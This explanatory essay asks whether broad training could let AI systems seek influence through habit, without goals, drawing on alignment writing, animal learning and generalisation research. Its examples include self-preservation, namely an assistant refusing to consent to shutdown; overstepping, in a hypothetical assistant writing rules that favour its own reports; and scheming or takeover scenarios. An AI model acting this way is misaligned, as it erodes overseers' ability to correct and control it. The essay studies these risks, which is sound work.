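# Whether broad training lets AI systems exploit new openings for influence by habit, without goals

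## Can a habit reach an opening it was never trained on?

In the literature on risks from artificial intelligence, influence-seeking means behaviour that tends to increase an AI system's own influence over people, resources or decisions. Most accounts explain it by goals. A system with a goal can usually get closer to it with more money, more access or more of a say, so it has a reason to seek them. A less common view is that the process that produces AI systems may keep and strengthen patterns of behaviour that happen to bring influence, roughly as natural selection keeps traits that happen to spread. The system would not need goals or any internal representation of influence.

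If an AI system's behaviour is only a habit, one would expect it to work in the situations where the system learned it and not much beyond them, but a changing society keeps producing situations that no system has encountered. Defenders of the view that habit is enough can answer that modern training is broad enough to make most new situations resemble old ones in the respects that matter. How good that answer is depends on what one means by a habit, a goal and a new situation, and on experimental evidence.

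### Training and selection

Developers usually train a large language model, the kind of system behind current chatbots and AI agents, in two phases. In pretraining, the model receives an enormous quantity of text split into small pieces and assigns a probability to every piece that might come next. An algorithm then adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probability of the piece that did come next. Over many adjustments the model picks up grammar, facts and a good deal about how people behave in meetings, markets and quarrels, because all of it helps with prediction. In reinforcement learning, the model performs tasks such as answering a question, repairing a program or operating a computer. A person or an automatic check grades the outcome, and the algorithm strengthens the behaviour that led to good grades. *Goals and Habits in the Brain* (Dolan and Dayan, 2013) describes the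 general form of such problems with four quantities: the states a learner can be in, the actions available in each state, the transitions those actions cause, and the utilities, meaning how much each state is worth. A policy is a choice of action for every state, and the learner has to find one that collects as much utility as possible over the long run.

The training distribution is the set of situations that both phases draw on, along with how often each one occurs. Filtering continues after training, because developers test versions of a model and drop some of them, and customers stay with the products they find useful. Selection is this whole process of keeping some patterns of behaviour and discarding others.

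### Patterns that seem to want something

Much of the discussion goes back to *What failure looks like*, a 2019 essay by Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems do what people intend). Half of the essay concerns what Christiano calls influence-seeking patterns. Christiano argues that machine learning tries out huge numbers of policies, keeps refining those that score well, and will eventually search among policies that model the world in detail. Any influence-seeking policy it finds then will also score well, because doing well in training is a good way to gain influence. The score alone cannot distinguish such a policy from one that simply does the job.

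Christiano did not know how often training would produce an influence-seeking policy, and gave a reason on each side. A wide variety of goals could lead to influence-seeking, whereas the goal the developers intended is a narrow target. But training works by small changes to policies that already succeed, so it might reach a policy that does roughly the right thing before influence-seeking is sophisticated enough to be an advantage. He still thought it very plausible that influence-seeking would appear by default. It would then be hard to remove, because giving more influence to systems that seem nice makes seeming nice the best strategy for getting influence. In the early years such systems would gain influence by being useful, for instance by making sensible policy recommendations so that more people consult them. The breaking point would come when society could no longer recover from many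 automated systems failing together, probably during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack.

Christiano writes of "patterns that want to seek and expand their own influence", with organisms, corrupt bureaucrats and growth-obsessed companies as examples, and of systems that adapt their behaviour to achieve specific goals. One can take "want" in a behaviourist sense, in which a system wants an outcome if it reliably brings that outcome about from many starting points and despite obstacles, whatever happens inside it. A growth-obsessed company wants growth in at least this sense. But parts of the argument need more than that. A policy that performs well *because* performance is a good strategy for gaining influence is choosing a means to an end. Systems that behave well for years and then stop, the first time stopping would benefit them, are responding to a change in what their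 behaviour would achieve, and they are doing so in a situation that, by definition, has never occurred before.

The goal-free version therefore modifies Christiano's account. It keeps the selection and the gain in influence but drops the strategy, so it needs another reason for selection to favour the pattern. One reason is that usefulness and influence often occur together. An assistant whose reports everyone relies on will please its users and also shape their decisions, whether or not anything in the system connects the two.

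Someone who denies that AI systems have goals can still find grounds for worry in evolutionary arguments about AI. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) and *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) both define "selfish" AI traits by their effects alone, as traits that expand AI systems' influence at the expense of humans. By this definition, an AI system that automates a task and leaves many people jobless has behaved selfishly, even if it has no idea what a human is. So has one that helps to build more capable but less interpretable successors. Competition selects for such traits because a developer who removes them may lose the market to one who does not. By the time the traits become obvious, people may depend on the systems too much to withdraw them.

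Defining influence-seeking by its effects appeals to goal-sceptics because it doesn't require goals, but the definition is easy to meet. A power loom that put weavers out of work would meet it, and nobody fears that looms will find new ways to displace people. An influence-seeking pattern would be more worrying than ordinary automation if it could gain influence in places where it had none before, and the definition leaves open whether it can.

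### What a rat's lever shows about goals and habits

Psychologists have a test for telling a goal from a habit. In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, Adams and Dickinson (1981) trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food and also gave them a second kind that did not depend on pressing. They then gave the experimental group an aversion to the earned food and the control group an aversion to the free food. *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005) reports that the earned food in the 1981 experiment was sucrose pellets. The experimenters repeatedly paired eating the pellets with an injection of lithium chloride, which makes rats ill, until the rats ate fewer of them.

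In the test, the rats could press the lever again, but pressing now produced nothing. If the lever had still delivered pellets, a rat could have learned during the test that pressing now led to something nasty. Without pellets, it could respond to the change only by combining two things it had learned on separate occasions, that the lever gives this food and that this food is now repellent. The rats with an aversion to the earned food pressed less than the rats with an aversion to the free food. A follow-up confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong, so a general loss of appetite does not explain the difference.

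This procedure is called outcome devaluation, and it can also give the opposite result. Bouton (2021) explains in *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* that rats with enough practice will often keep pressing for a pellet they would refuse if offered it. Their pressing has become a habit, a response that is triggered by a kind of situation and does not depend on the current value of its outcome. In goal-directed behaviour, by contrast, the animal acts for the sake of an outcome that it represents, and changes what it does when the outcome loses its value or the action stops being the way to get it. This last condition can be tested separately. Dolan and Dayan note that a goal-directed animal presses less if the food starts arriving just as often without a press.

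In the terms of reinforcement learning the contrast takes two lines. A goal-directed learner in situation *s* scores each action *a* afresh, by adding up over the possible outcomes *o*:

score(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *s*, *a*) × U(*o*)

Here P is how likely the action is to produce the outcome, and U is what the outcome is worth *now*. A habitual learner looks up a stored strength, h(*s*, *a*), which past rewards built up. Lithium chloride immediately lowers U for the pellet, so the planner's score for pressing falls too. The habitual learner's stored strength stays the same until new experience of pressing gradually lowers it. A real planner would look several steps ahead, but it would differ from the habitual learner in the same way.

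Repetition alone does not turn an action into a habit. According to Bouton, rats that press freely for long stretches can form a habit after about 360 pairings of press and pellet. Bouton's laboratory also ran a version in which a 30-second tone signalled that pellets were available, and the behaviour was still goal-directed after more than a thousand pairings. Only about half of those tones brought a pellet. When the experimenters made sure that every tone brought at least one, a habit did form. Bouton's explanation is that animals stop attending to what they are doing once the reward becomes predictable.

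Habits can also be selective. In *Stimulus control of habits* (2023), rats learned to press one lever at one signal and a different lever at another. After the food was devalued, they still chose the correct lever for each signal and pressed it about as much as rats whose food had kept its value. So a system can respond appropriately to different situations without taking the outcome into account. This matters for AI because people tend to take an appropriate response as a sign of purpose.

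A lack of change after devaluation also doesn't prove that an animal has no goal, because it can have other causes. Balleine and colleagues describe rats that had a single session of pressing for sucrose and a single bout of illness. These rats pressed less only if they had tasted the sucrose again before the test. Otherwise they kept pressing, apparently because they had not yet registered that the sucrose was now unpleasant, although other researchers have found a drop without the second taste. Laboratories still use the method. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, published in 2026, mice with limited training pressed less after 45 minutes of free access to the flavour they had been working for than after the same time with another flavour. Whether anyone can run a fair version of the test on a language model is a separate question.

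### The taste for sugar

Evolution is the best-known case of selection producing behaviour that serves an end the organism does not have in mind. For most of human history, sweetness marked scarce and valuable calories, and people who liked it left more descendants. Selection preserved the liking without making people calculate how each mouthful would affect their number of grandchildren. The same liking now draws people to cheap chocolate and soft drinks, where it often does harm.

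In *The Past Explains the Present*, Tooby and Cosmides (1990) argue that present conditions cannot explain how an organism is built, because selection cannot act on future conditions. In their view, adaptations arose in response to recurring features of past environments, and when they work today, it is because the present resembles the past in the ways those adaptations detect.

An adaptation can work through flexible pursuit of a goal as well as through habit. A person who craves chocolate may look up a shop's opening hours and plan a route, and would change the plan if the shop closed. Tooby and Cosmides accept that some psychological mechanisms contain goal-seeking parts, which regulate behaviour to reach a state that the organism represents. They deny that fitness is the goal. Similarly, an AI system might have small goals, such as finishing a report, and no goal of gaining influence,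 while selection has left it with ways of finishing reports that gain influence. The argument about influence does not depend on the stronger claim that AI systems have no goals at all.

The human taste for sugar also suggests that a selected response can occur outside the conditions that selected for it. Our ancestors never encountered soft drinks, but we respond to them as our ancestors did to sweet food, because the tongue detects the sugar in them. A new situation can trigger an old response if it contains the feature that response depends on. Whether the response still helps us is a separate question, and the same distinction applies to AI. A trained pattern may well carry over to a new situation without bringing the system any influence there.

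### The objection from novelty

In a hypothetical case, a company uses an AI purchasing assistant to compare suppliers and write reports for its buyers. The company then sets up a committee to decide which systems get access to its data, and a manager asks the assistant to draft the committee's rules. Nothing in the assistant's training involved such a committee. It writes rules that make its own reports the committee's default source of information. The manager's request created an opening, a situation in which some available action would increase the system's influence, and the assistant took it.

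Suppose someone explains the draft by saying that selection gave the assistant an influence-seeking habit. The objection from novelty says that this cannot be right, or at least cannot be right often enough to matter:

1. Selection shapes a system's responses only to situations that occurred in training, testing or deployment.
2. A habit responds only to the kinds of situation in which the system acquired it.
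3. Gaining influence over a changing society depends on openings that did not occur there.
4. So a system with nothing but habits would stop gaining influence as the openings changed, and goal-free influence-seeking would stall.

The premise about selection is close to what Tooby and Cosmides say about evolution, but they also apply it to planning. They argue that even the mechanisms people use to deal with novelty depend on categories that the past shaped. A planner has to recognise the committee as something worth influencing before it can plan to influence it, so the past constrains goals as well as habits. The objector needs another reason to think that goals cope better with novelty than habits do.

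Experiments on rats suggest that habits transfer poorly to new contexts. In work that Bouton reviews, experimenters trained a lever-pressing habit in one box, devalued the food in all the boxes, and then tested the rats in a box with a different smell, look and feel, where they had never learned to press for food. The rats pressed less there, which showed that the behaviour had become goal-directed again, although it remained a habit in the original box. Pressing that was still goal-directed, after only a little training, stayed so in every box. Bouton concludes that goal-direction transfers well between contexts and habit does not. This supports the objection that habits do not carry over to new openings more strongly than it first appears to, because a new institution is a much bigger change than a new smell and floor, and because the rats had an older, goal-directed form of the behaviour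 to fall back on. A system that never had such a form would be left with a weakened habit.

Still, these rats learned their habits in a single box. The experiments don't show how widely the habits would have applied if the rats had been trained in thousands of boxes with different levers, foods and signals. The objection extends a result about narrow training to broad training without an argument, and the reply addresses this gap.

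The claim that influence depends on new openings is harder to contest. Christiano himself says that a more complex world offers influence-seekers more channels. The closest published version of the whole objection is an exchange in the comments on *Some thoughts on risks from narrow, non-agentic AI*, a 2021 post by the AI researcher Richard Ngo. Ngo thought that Facebook's news feed weakly steers the future towards political polarisation without being an agent, and he asked whether this should trouble anyone who cares about the long term. Christiano replied that the feed steers the world towards polarisation about as much as a toaster steers it towards toast. Its effect rests on a chance association between what it promotes in the short run and what follows, and a better feed would not be better at polarising. The two agreed that such systems could steer the very long-term future only with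 some kind of generalisation, meaning that what the systems learned carried over to cases beyond those they learned from. Christiano also accepted, informally, that non-agentic reasoning is no cause for concern, but only if everything that steers the future is called agentic. A goal-free pattern that steered the future would then count as agentic too.

If steering the long-term future requires generalisation, the goal-free view holds only if habits can generalise, and much of the argument then depends on what "situation" means in the first two premises. If it means a particular occasion, such as this committee, in this company, on this day, then selection has never shaped a response to anything that will happen again. The objection would then rule out all habits, including the rat's, since no two presses are alike in every detail. If "situation" means a type of occasion, such as a request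 to write rules about who informs whom, a system may have met that type many times before it meets a new case. The case can be new on the surface, with unfamiliar names and details, or new in structure, with unfamiliar relations among its parts. Which cases count as alike for a given model depends on its representations, the internal encodings it makes of its inputs, and calling a behaviour a habit does not tell us what those representations are.

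The reply to the objection relies on the broad reading, that pretraining on vast amounts of human text and reinforcement learning in many environments cover the general forms of influence-seeking. On this view, an opening with new details resembles openings the system has met before, and the resemblance triggers the same behaviour even if the system has no goal of gaining influence.

Tooby and Cosmides propose something similar for animals. In their account, emotions sort each new situation into one of the classes that recurred in evolution, so that an organism "meets the present only as a version of the past". Applied to AI systems, the idea is a conjecture about what broad training does. In the exchange with Ngo, Christiano raised a related question, whether a system that had learned to get high rewards across a wide range of simulated environments would keep trying to get them in the real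 world. He called such questions "pretty wide open". However, he was asking whether motives carry over, and the reply depends only on behaviour carrying over.

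## The case that broad training makes new openings familiar

Someone who thinks habits are enough can accept most of the objection from novelty. Perhaps selection does shape responses only to situations that have occurred, and perhaps a habit does cover only the kinds of situation in which a system acquired it. The dispute is then about whether new openings fall outside those kinds. To show that they usually don't, the defender of habits needs four claims:

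1. Coverage: human text and training tasks contain many cases of someone gaining influence.
2. Abstraction: the model encodes what these cases have in common as well as their details.
3. Activation: a new case with the same structure triggers the response that went with the old ones.
4. Execution: the response fits the new details well enough to work.

Each claim could turn out to be false even if the ones before it are true.

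### The committee case, claim by claim

No training document describes the data-access committee whose rules the purchasing assistant drafted in its own favour, but books and websites describe many people doing similar things. Secretaries have shaped meetings by writing the minutes, and civil servants have shaped policy by choosing which papers reached the minister. Credit rating agencies became more powerful once investors' rules referred to their ratings. These examples all fit one schema, an abstract pattern of situation and response that applies to many cases. The schema is roughly "whoever supplies the information gains a say in the decision". Reinforcement learning could add cases in which the model itself acted. If a model shares a long task with other programs and scores better when they all rely on its notes, training will strengthen whatever it did to make that happen. Training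 would not cover the committee case if examples like these were rare, or if most of the influence in human text came from things a software assistant doesn't have, such as charm, inheritance or military force.

Abstraction is how the model groups these cases. A person can see that the minister's civil servant and the purchasing assistant are in similar positions. The model might instead group the manager's request with other requests about purchasing or writing rules, in which case the civil servant's case wouldn't affect what it does.

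Activation is the claim that a model will respond to such openings by seeking influence. A model may group the cases correctly and still not respond that way. For example, it could write a good essay on how secretaries gain power over committees and then draft neutral rules. Human text also describes many people who turn such chances down, which is the starting point for one of the rival views.

To succeed, the draft must then name the right reports, fit the company's approval procedure and be accepted by a manager who reads it. A clause copied from a parish council's rules would bring the assistant no influence.

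An argument with four steps is weaker than it feels. If each claim has an 80 per cent chance of being true, given the ones before it, the chance that all four are true is only about 41 per cent. But the argument doesn't require the response to succeed at every opening. A company may run thousands of copies of the same assistant, so a pattern that works at one opening in fifty could still lead to a lot of influence over time.

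### Measuring resemblance

The argument depends on how much a new case resembles an old one. In 1987 the psychologist Roger Shepard proposed a universal law of generalisation that makes this precise. Suppose a bird has eaten an earthworm and finds another that looks slightly different. Under this law, the probability that the bird treats the second worm like the first falls exponentially with how different the two seem to the bird, which need not match any physical measurement.

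Shepard and Kannappan (1990), in *Connectionist Implementation of a Theory of Generalization*, derive the curve by assuming that the bird takes the first worm to belong to a region of similar things that all have the same consequence, without knowing the region's location, size or shape. Almost any region that contains the first worm also contains its near neighbours, but only a large one would contain something very different. Averaged over the possible regions, the probability that another thing has the same consequence falls roughly exponentially with its distance from the first worm. As the bird learns which other things are good to eat, its responses should move towards the true probabilities.

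The law has held up in very different settings. According to *Shepard's Universal Law Supported by Honeybees in Spatial Generalization*, honeybees follow it when they generalise over the distance and direction to a landmark. *The Universal Law of Generalization Holds for Naturalistic Stimuli* (2023) reports robust support from more than 600,000 human judgments of natural images, although the correlation between similarity and generalisation varied considerably between domains. The exact shape of the curve is less certain. Nosofsky (1988) found that a Gaussian curve, which falls much faster at long distances, described his identification and categorisation data better.

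Shepard's law relates one old case to one new case. For a system with many stored cases, one can add up their contributions, as some models of human categorisation do. The strength of a response in a new situation *x* is then

R(*x*) = Σ *a*ᵢ × exp(−d(*x*, *x*ᵢ))

where the sum runs over the stored cases *x*ᵢ. The weight *a*ᵢ is how strongly training attached the response to case *i*, and it can be negative if training discouraged the response there. The distance d is the distance in the model's own representation. The response occurs if R(*x*) reaches some threshold.

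Suppose the new situation is the committee, three stored cases each have a weight of 1, and the threshold is also 1. The distances below are invented. One set compares the cases by surface details, and the other by who informs whom.

| Stored case | Surface distance | Contribution | Abstract distance | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A civil servant chooses a minister's papers | 6 | 0.0025 | 0.5 | 0.607 |
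| A secretary writes a council's minutes | 7 | 0.0009 | 0.7 | 0.497 |
| Investors' rules refer to an agency's ratings | 8 | 0.0003 | 1.0 | 0.368 |
| Total, R(*x*) | | 0.004 | | 1.47 |

Whether an opening is new to a model depends on how the model represents it. Given the same three stored cases and the same committee, a model that represents the abstract relation passes the threshold, while a model that represents only surface details falls far short, so the committee is new to it. The fact that nobody had set up such a committee before therefore doesn't prove the objector's claim that the opening is new to a model, and the fact that people can see the resemblance doesn't prove the defender's claim that it is familiar.

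Under the formula, many dissimilar cases could also have the same effect as a few similar ones. About 1,100 cases at a distance of 7 would together reach the threshold, and 1,100 is a tiny number in a training set of trillions of words. If that were enough, the assistant would seek influence even when someone asked it for a recipe. Nosofsky's curve avoids this problem by using exp(−d²) instead of exp(−d). The three abstract distances then give 1.76, not far from before, but a case at distance 7 contributes so little that no realistic number of them would matter. A real model also has many possible responses, each with its own sum, so a strong resemblance to giving recipes would usually outweigh a faint resemblance to influence-seeking.

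The formula represents coverage by the number of stored cases, abstraction by the distances, and activation by the threshold. It leaves out execution, because R(*x*) measures how strongly a response occurs, not how well it works. *Evolving to Generalize* (O'Connor, 2017) offers a simple model that includes success. A learner has an urn for every state of the world, and each urn starts with one ball of a different colour for each possible act. The learner draws a ball from the urn for the current state, performs the matching act, then returns the ball and adds more of the same colour in proportion to the payoff. A learner that generalises also adds balls of that colour to the urns for similar states, with fewer balls for less similar ones. It has no goals or foresight, but it soon responds sensibly to states it has rarely met.

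Generalising makes a learner less precise, because the best act for one state is only roughly right for the next, and the learner keeps carrying slightly wrong acts across. O'Connor shows that learners who don't generalise do better in the long run, but that generalisation can speed up learning and can evolve when early results count. This supports the habit explanation, because a system never reaches the long run in a society that keeps producing new openings. The committee will adopt its first rules only once, so a passable draft at that moment is more useful than a perfect one after a hundred committees. However, O'Connor assumes that a nearly right act earns nearly the full payoff, which isn't true of some openings. A rule that names the wrong committee gives the assistant no influence, however close it came. The model also takes the similarities between states as given, so it doesn't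 show whether a language model finds the right ones.

### What language models treat as similar

A language model doesn't keep a list of stored cases, so the formula might seem to be only a loose analogy. Domingos (2020), in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*, gives a reason to take it more literally. Gradient descent is the usual training algorithm, which adjusts a network's internal numbers in small steps, each in the direction that most reduces its errors. Domingos proves that, as the steps become infinitely small, the output of the trained network becomes

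*y* = Σ *a*ᵢ K(*x*, *x*ᵢ) + *b*

Here *b* is what the network would have produced before training, and *a*ᵢ reflects how much example *i* mattered to the errors during training. K measures how similar two inputs are, meaning how similarly small changes to the network's internal numbers would have changed its outputs for both, added up over the whole of training. Inputs can be similar in this sense without looking alike. In Domingos's example, the peaks of a sine wave are all close together by this kind of measure, however far apart they are along the axis.

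The match with R(*x*) is imperfect. K is not an exponential function of a distance, and the weights in Domingos's formula vary with the new input. Real training takes steps of finite size, and how far the result extends to larger steps is an open question. The theorem also assumes a fixed set of examples with known answers, which fits pretraining better than it fits reinforcement learning.

A more basic difficulty for the defender is that the theorem applies to any model trained by gradient descent. If training produced a network that planned ahead, its outputs would still be a weighted sum over training examples. So the theorem cannot show that a network has habits but no goals. Domingos also uses the theorem to explain why networks can fail abruptly as an input moves away from the nearest training example, which is what the objector expects at a new opening.

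Whether the committee is close to the civil servant for an actual language model is an empirical question. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) estimated which training texts did most to produce particular answers. They used influence functions, which approximate how a model would change if its developers added a given text to its training data.

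In one exchange that Grosse and colleagues studied, a user tells an AI assistant that an experiment is over and asks it to consent to being shut down. The assistant refuses and expresses a wish to keep existing and learning. For a model with 810 million parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), the 20 most influential texts shared short strings of words with the assistant's answer but had little to do with its meaning. One was about Anglican churches in colonial America that had grown used to "existing" under their own authority. For a model with 52 billion parameters, the top texts shared few words with the answer but had a similar theme. In one, a spaceship's computer named Hal pleads with the crew to stay. Another follows a man close to death in a desert, and a third describes a day of chronic illness as an argument between parts of the body.

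This is the best direct evidence for abstraction among the work discussed here, and its subject is close to influence-seeking, since a system that avoids shutdown keeps whatever influence it has. Grosse and colleagues also found that a typical answer drew on many texts rather than a handful, which is what we would expect if many weak contributions add up. But the answer came from an assistant with further training, while the calculations used models that had only been pretrained, and the search covered only part of their training data. One finding counts against the defender, because a text's estimated influence fell almost to zero when its key phrases came in the opposite order. Someone who understands that the person who writes the minutes gains a say will recognise the pattern whichever half comes first. These models were small by current standards, and the change between 810 million and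 52 billion parameters suggests that larger ones abstract more, though two sizes are weak evidence of a trend.

There is also evidence that what a model represents as similar affects how far its learning carries over. *Similarity All The Way Up* (Rakshit, Goldberg and Conklin, 2026) examined how 12 language models encode 38 Indo-European languages. Nobody had taught the models which languages are related, but their encodings reproduced much of the family tree. They grouped Hindi and Urdu together despite their different scripts, but split the Slavic languages by whether they use the Cyrillic or Latin alphabet. Among the eight models tested on a reasoning task in several languages, those with encodings closer to the tree tended to do better. This held for the two measures of closeness that capture broad groupings, but not for the strictest, which requires exact local matches. The evidence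 is a correlation among a few older models, and languages are very different from committees. Still, it suggests that a model can sort the same material partly by structure and partly by appearance, so abstraction may work for some openings and fail for others.

### The same puzzle in human evolution

Evolutionary psychologists have faced a version of the objection from novelty in explaining humans. In *Unraveling the Enigma of Human Intelligence*, Cosmides and Tooby (2002) distinguish dedicated intelligence, which solves a fixed set of problems well, from improvisational intelligence, which exploits the peculiarities of a single situation. Their example of improvisational intelligence is the Trojan horse, which got the Greeks into Troy after ten years of ordinary fighting had failed.

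Any computing system has to sort a problem into some general class before it can apply a procedure to it, and evolution can build ways of sorting only for classes that came up again and again. This makes it hard to explain how evolution could produce a brain that improvises by responding to what is unique about a situation. Human colour vision shows the limits of a system specialised for recurring conditions. It corrects for natural changes in daylight, so a leaf looks green at noon and at dusk, but it cannot correct for a sodium street lamp because no light like that existed while it evolved.

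Cosmides and Tooby offer only a tentative solution. Many specialised abilities working together can handle more problems than any one of them, and a new situation can be a new combination of familiar elements. One can see the same man as a physical object, an animal, a son or an agent with beliefs, and each view suggests different actions. On this view, improvisation should stall when an element is truly new. It seems possible in the committee, since managers, rules, reports and permissions are all familiar and only their arrangement is new.

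Other psychologists proposed that humans had adapted to novelty itself. Chiappe and MacDonald (2005) described general intelligence as an adaptation to novelty and unpredictability that works in every domain, and they rejected the rule that selection needs recurring conditions. Kanazawa (2004, 2010) described it as a specialised adaptation to problems that had never occurred before. His examples were a lightning fire near the camp, the worst drought in a hundred years, and a flash flood that cuts someone off from their band. Each problem was different, but Kanazawa thought such problems had come up often enough, and mattered enough for survival, to drive selection.

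Koenigshofer (2017), in *General Intelligence*, replies that a problem cannot be non-recurrent and also happen often enough for an adaptation to evolve. Chiappe and MacDonald face the same difficulty, because their definition of an adaptation requires a trait to help its bearers with "sufficient frequency" over evolutionary time. Kanazawa had said that lightning never strikes the same place twice, so each fire is a new problem. Koenigshofer answers that, by this reasoning, an apple that fell on Newton's head in Yorkshire and one that fell on it in London would be unrelated events, and Newton would have had no general law to discover.

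Koenigshofer's own solution divides every event into two parts:

E = I + n

The letter I stands for relations that recur from case to case, and n for details that don't. Because the details keep changing over many generations, selection can respond only to the relations. The lightning fire occurs at a new place and time, but it still destroys what is in its path, water and dirt still put it out, and it resembles earlier fires. Koenigshofer names three relations found in nearly every problem: cause and effect, events that reliably occur together, and similarity. On this view, general intelligence is a set of adaptations to these relations, not to novelty.

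Kanazawa could answer that "a problem with no ready solution" is itself a kind of problem that can recur. But selection can hardly adapt people to a category that contains everything they have not met before, as critics whom Koenigshofer cites have argued. Koenigshofer gives a better account by specifying what recurred.

It transfers easily to the committee, where the company, its data and the wording of the request are n, and the relation between those who supply information and those who decide is I. But this relation is far narrower than cause and effect. Selection could respond to causation because every problem contains it, but that doesn't show that training contains enough cases of a relation this specific. A relation present in every problem, on the other hand, would give no guidance on what to do about a committee. The charge that the reply is trivial draws on this dilemma.

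For the response to work, the system must also get the details from somewhere. Koenigshofer argues that when the recurring part of a problem isn't enough to solve it, selection produces a form of learning that fills in the rest. Indigo buntings, a species of migratory songbird, inherit a readiness to steer by the point around which the night sky turns. They have to learn which star is currently at that point, because the star there changes too quickly for genes to record. A language model could work similarly, getting the schema from training and the names and procedures from the documents in its context.

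However, Koenigshofer thinks the abilities evolution produced include causal reasoning and reasoning by analogy. A person can work out that water will stop the fire but that more water won't help with the flood. Someone who believes that exploiting new openings requires goals can therefore cite the same history, because humans exploit unique situations partly by working out what will lead to what. In a footnote, Koenigshofer reports a finding that general intelligence is related to deliberate memory for which events go together, but not to automatic learning of the same thing. This suggests that intelligence belongs to model-based learning, which supports the kind of calculation a goal-directed rat makes about its lever, and not to model-free learning, which builds up stored strengths. Similarly, in Cosmides and Tooby's solution, familiar elements suggest several courses of action, and then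 "evaluation systems that recognize valuable outcomes" choose among them.

Someone who defends the habit explanation can accept that an AI system reasons and still deny that it has a goal. An assistant might use analogy to recognise the committee as an opening, and causal knowledge to fit its draft to the company's procedures. If it would write the same draft even when influence had become worthless to it, its influence-seeking is still a habit by the standard of outcome devaluation, though a much more intelligent habit than a rat's lever-pressing. The evolutionary precedent thus supports the idea that old structure can prepare a mind for new details, but gives little support to the idea that habit alone is enough.

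### Heuristics first, goals afterwards

Belrose and Pope (2024) offer a more direct precedent for the habit view in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, where they defend what they call goal reductionism. On this view, a trained AI system has no true underlying goal. It has learned many "contextually-activated heuristics", rules of thumb triggered by particular kinds of situation. People may find it convenient to sum up the resulting behaviour as the pursuit of a goal, and the system may even describe itself that way, but these descriptions come after the behaviour.

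Pope had earlier worked on a similar idea about people. In CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), Pope and Alex Turner, a researcher at that Berkeley centre for AI safety, proposed that human values are influences on decisions, and that particular contexts activate these influences. When someone sees a friend smile and feels rewarded, the brain strengthens the thoughts that came just before, such as the decision to tell a joke. After many such occasions, being with friends triggers thoughts of that kind.

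Belrose and Pope used goal reductionism to argue against expecting scheming, in which an AI system pretends to share its developers' aims while planning to escape and gain power. Joe Carlsmith, a researcher on AI risk, had set out a counting argument for taking scheming seriously. The argument is that a schemer can have almost any goal and still behave well in training, while a system that doesn't scheme needs a fairly specific goal. There are therefore more possible schemers than non-schemers, so other things being equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

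Belrose and Pope answer with a parallel counting argument that leads to a false conclusion. A network in one experiment learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples, out of 100 million possible pairs. The rules that fit those examples but fail on most other pairs vastly outnumber the rules that add correctly, so a counting argument would lead us to expect the network to fail on new sums, but it succeeded. Carlsmith replied that counting can mislead us in one case and still be a reasonable guide in another. If Bob chose golf in a city with far more cinemas than golf courses, we have learned something about his taste in leisure, but we may still expect him to eat at one of the city's thousand Chinese restaurants rather than its only Indian one.

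Belrose and Pope reject goal realism, the view that goals are more basic than behaviour, as if a system had a slot for its goal and a separate engine for achieving whatever was in the slot. This view could be used to defend the counting argument. They argue that such a separation is inefficient because the engine must keep information that would be useful only for other goals, and that training a whole network for its task usually works better. They put the probability that scheming will emerge spontaneously at perhaps 0.1 per cent or less.

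Someone can accept Belrose and Pope's mechanism without being as reassured by it as they are. Their estimate is for scheming, which involves hidden plans and deception, but a pattern of seeking influence doesn't need either. The purchasing assistant could write its rules openly, and the manager might approve them as a sensible way to keep the committee informed. Belrose and Pope also say that a model trained on data that illustrates the pursuit of a goal will produce behaviour that people can usefully describe as pursuing that goal. If the data illustrate the pursuit of influence, the model should produce behaviour that people can usefully describe as pursuing influence. Coverage and activation together amount to the same claim.

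Neural networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change a little. Belrose and Pope take this as evidence against scheming, because a schemer would have to switch from good behaviour to bad on a subtle cue. The same tendency supports the case for habits, because it makes a response learned at one opening likely to carry over to a similar one.

Belrose and Pope leave open which patterns become stronger or weaker in different kinds of unfamiliar situations. Both the defender and the objector need an answer, and goal reductionism alone doesn't provide one. An example in the same essay suggests the answer could count against the defender. In it, a hospital system asks a language model for many possible plans for an operation and picks the one that a second model, trained on past cases, rates least likely to lead to a malpractice suit. Belrose and Pope expect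 that, with enough plans to choose from, the system would pick something absurd, such as having the staff clean the operating room constantly and never operate. They don't expect it to blackmail the administrator into cancelling all surgery, because nothing in the past cases would give such a plan an extreme score. A learned pattern in an unfamiliar situation may likewise fail in execution, producing a clumsy imitation of influence-seeking that gains no influence.

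If execution did hold across many openings, heuristics would become harder to distinguish from goals. By the behaviourist standard, a set of heuristics that reliably gained influence despite obstacles would count as wanting influence. In the comments on the essay, Belrose wrote that the two had not meant to deny that some AI systems will be well described as having goals. The researcher Matthew Barnett replied that even a reductionist can sensibly say that an AI system wants things, just as people say it of one another, and doubted that the distinction made much difference. Belrose answered that they had attacked goal realism to block one way of rescuing the counting argument.

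## The case that new openings call for something that works like a goal

Supporters of one rival to the habit explanation argue that a system needs something that works like a goal to keep exploiting a new opening. They can accept that the opening looks familiar enough to trigger an old response, but they doubt that the response would get far, because exploiting an opening usually takes many steps and the later ones run into unforeseeable obstacles.

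### Soares on long tasks

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from advanced AI, made this argument in 2023. Some people were then saying that language models had turned out to want very little, and asking when those who had expected goal-driven AI would change their minds. Soares agreed that the models showed little sign of wanting anything. He claimed that this was more or less the same fact as their being poor at long tasks, such as a large and original engineering project or a series of novels in which early hints become important later.

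A long task in the real world brings surprises that nobody can list beforehand. To finish it, a system has to notice each surprise, find a way past it and return to the same target. Soares calls this wanting "in the behaviorist sense", so by his definition a system that can do long tasks wants something.

A chess program is a small example, since being able to win however its opponent moves is the same as being able to steer the game to checkmate from many positions. A blender that chops apples isn't an example. But if it spat out oranges someone had put in it, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in, people would start to say that it wanted to blend apples. They could say so without any opinion about its inner life. Soares treats this kind of wanting as a matter of degree, so a system that can get past only a few obstacles has a little of it.

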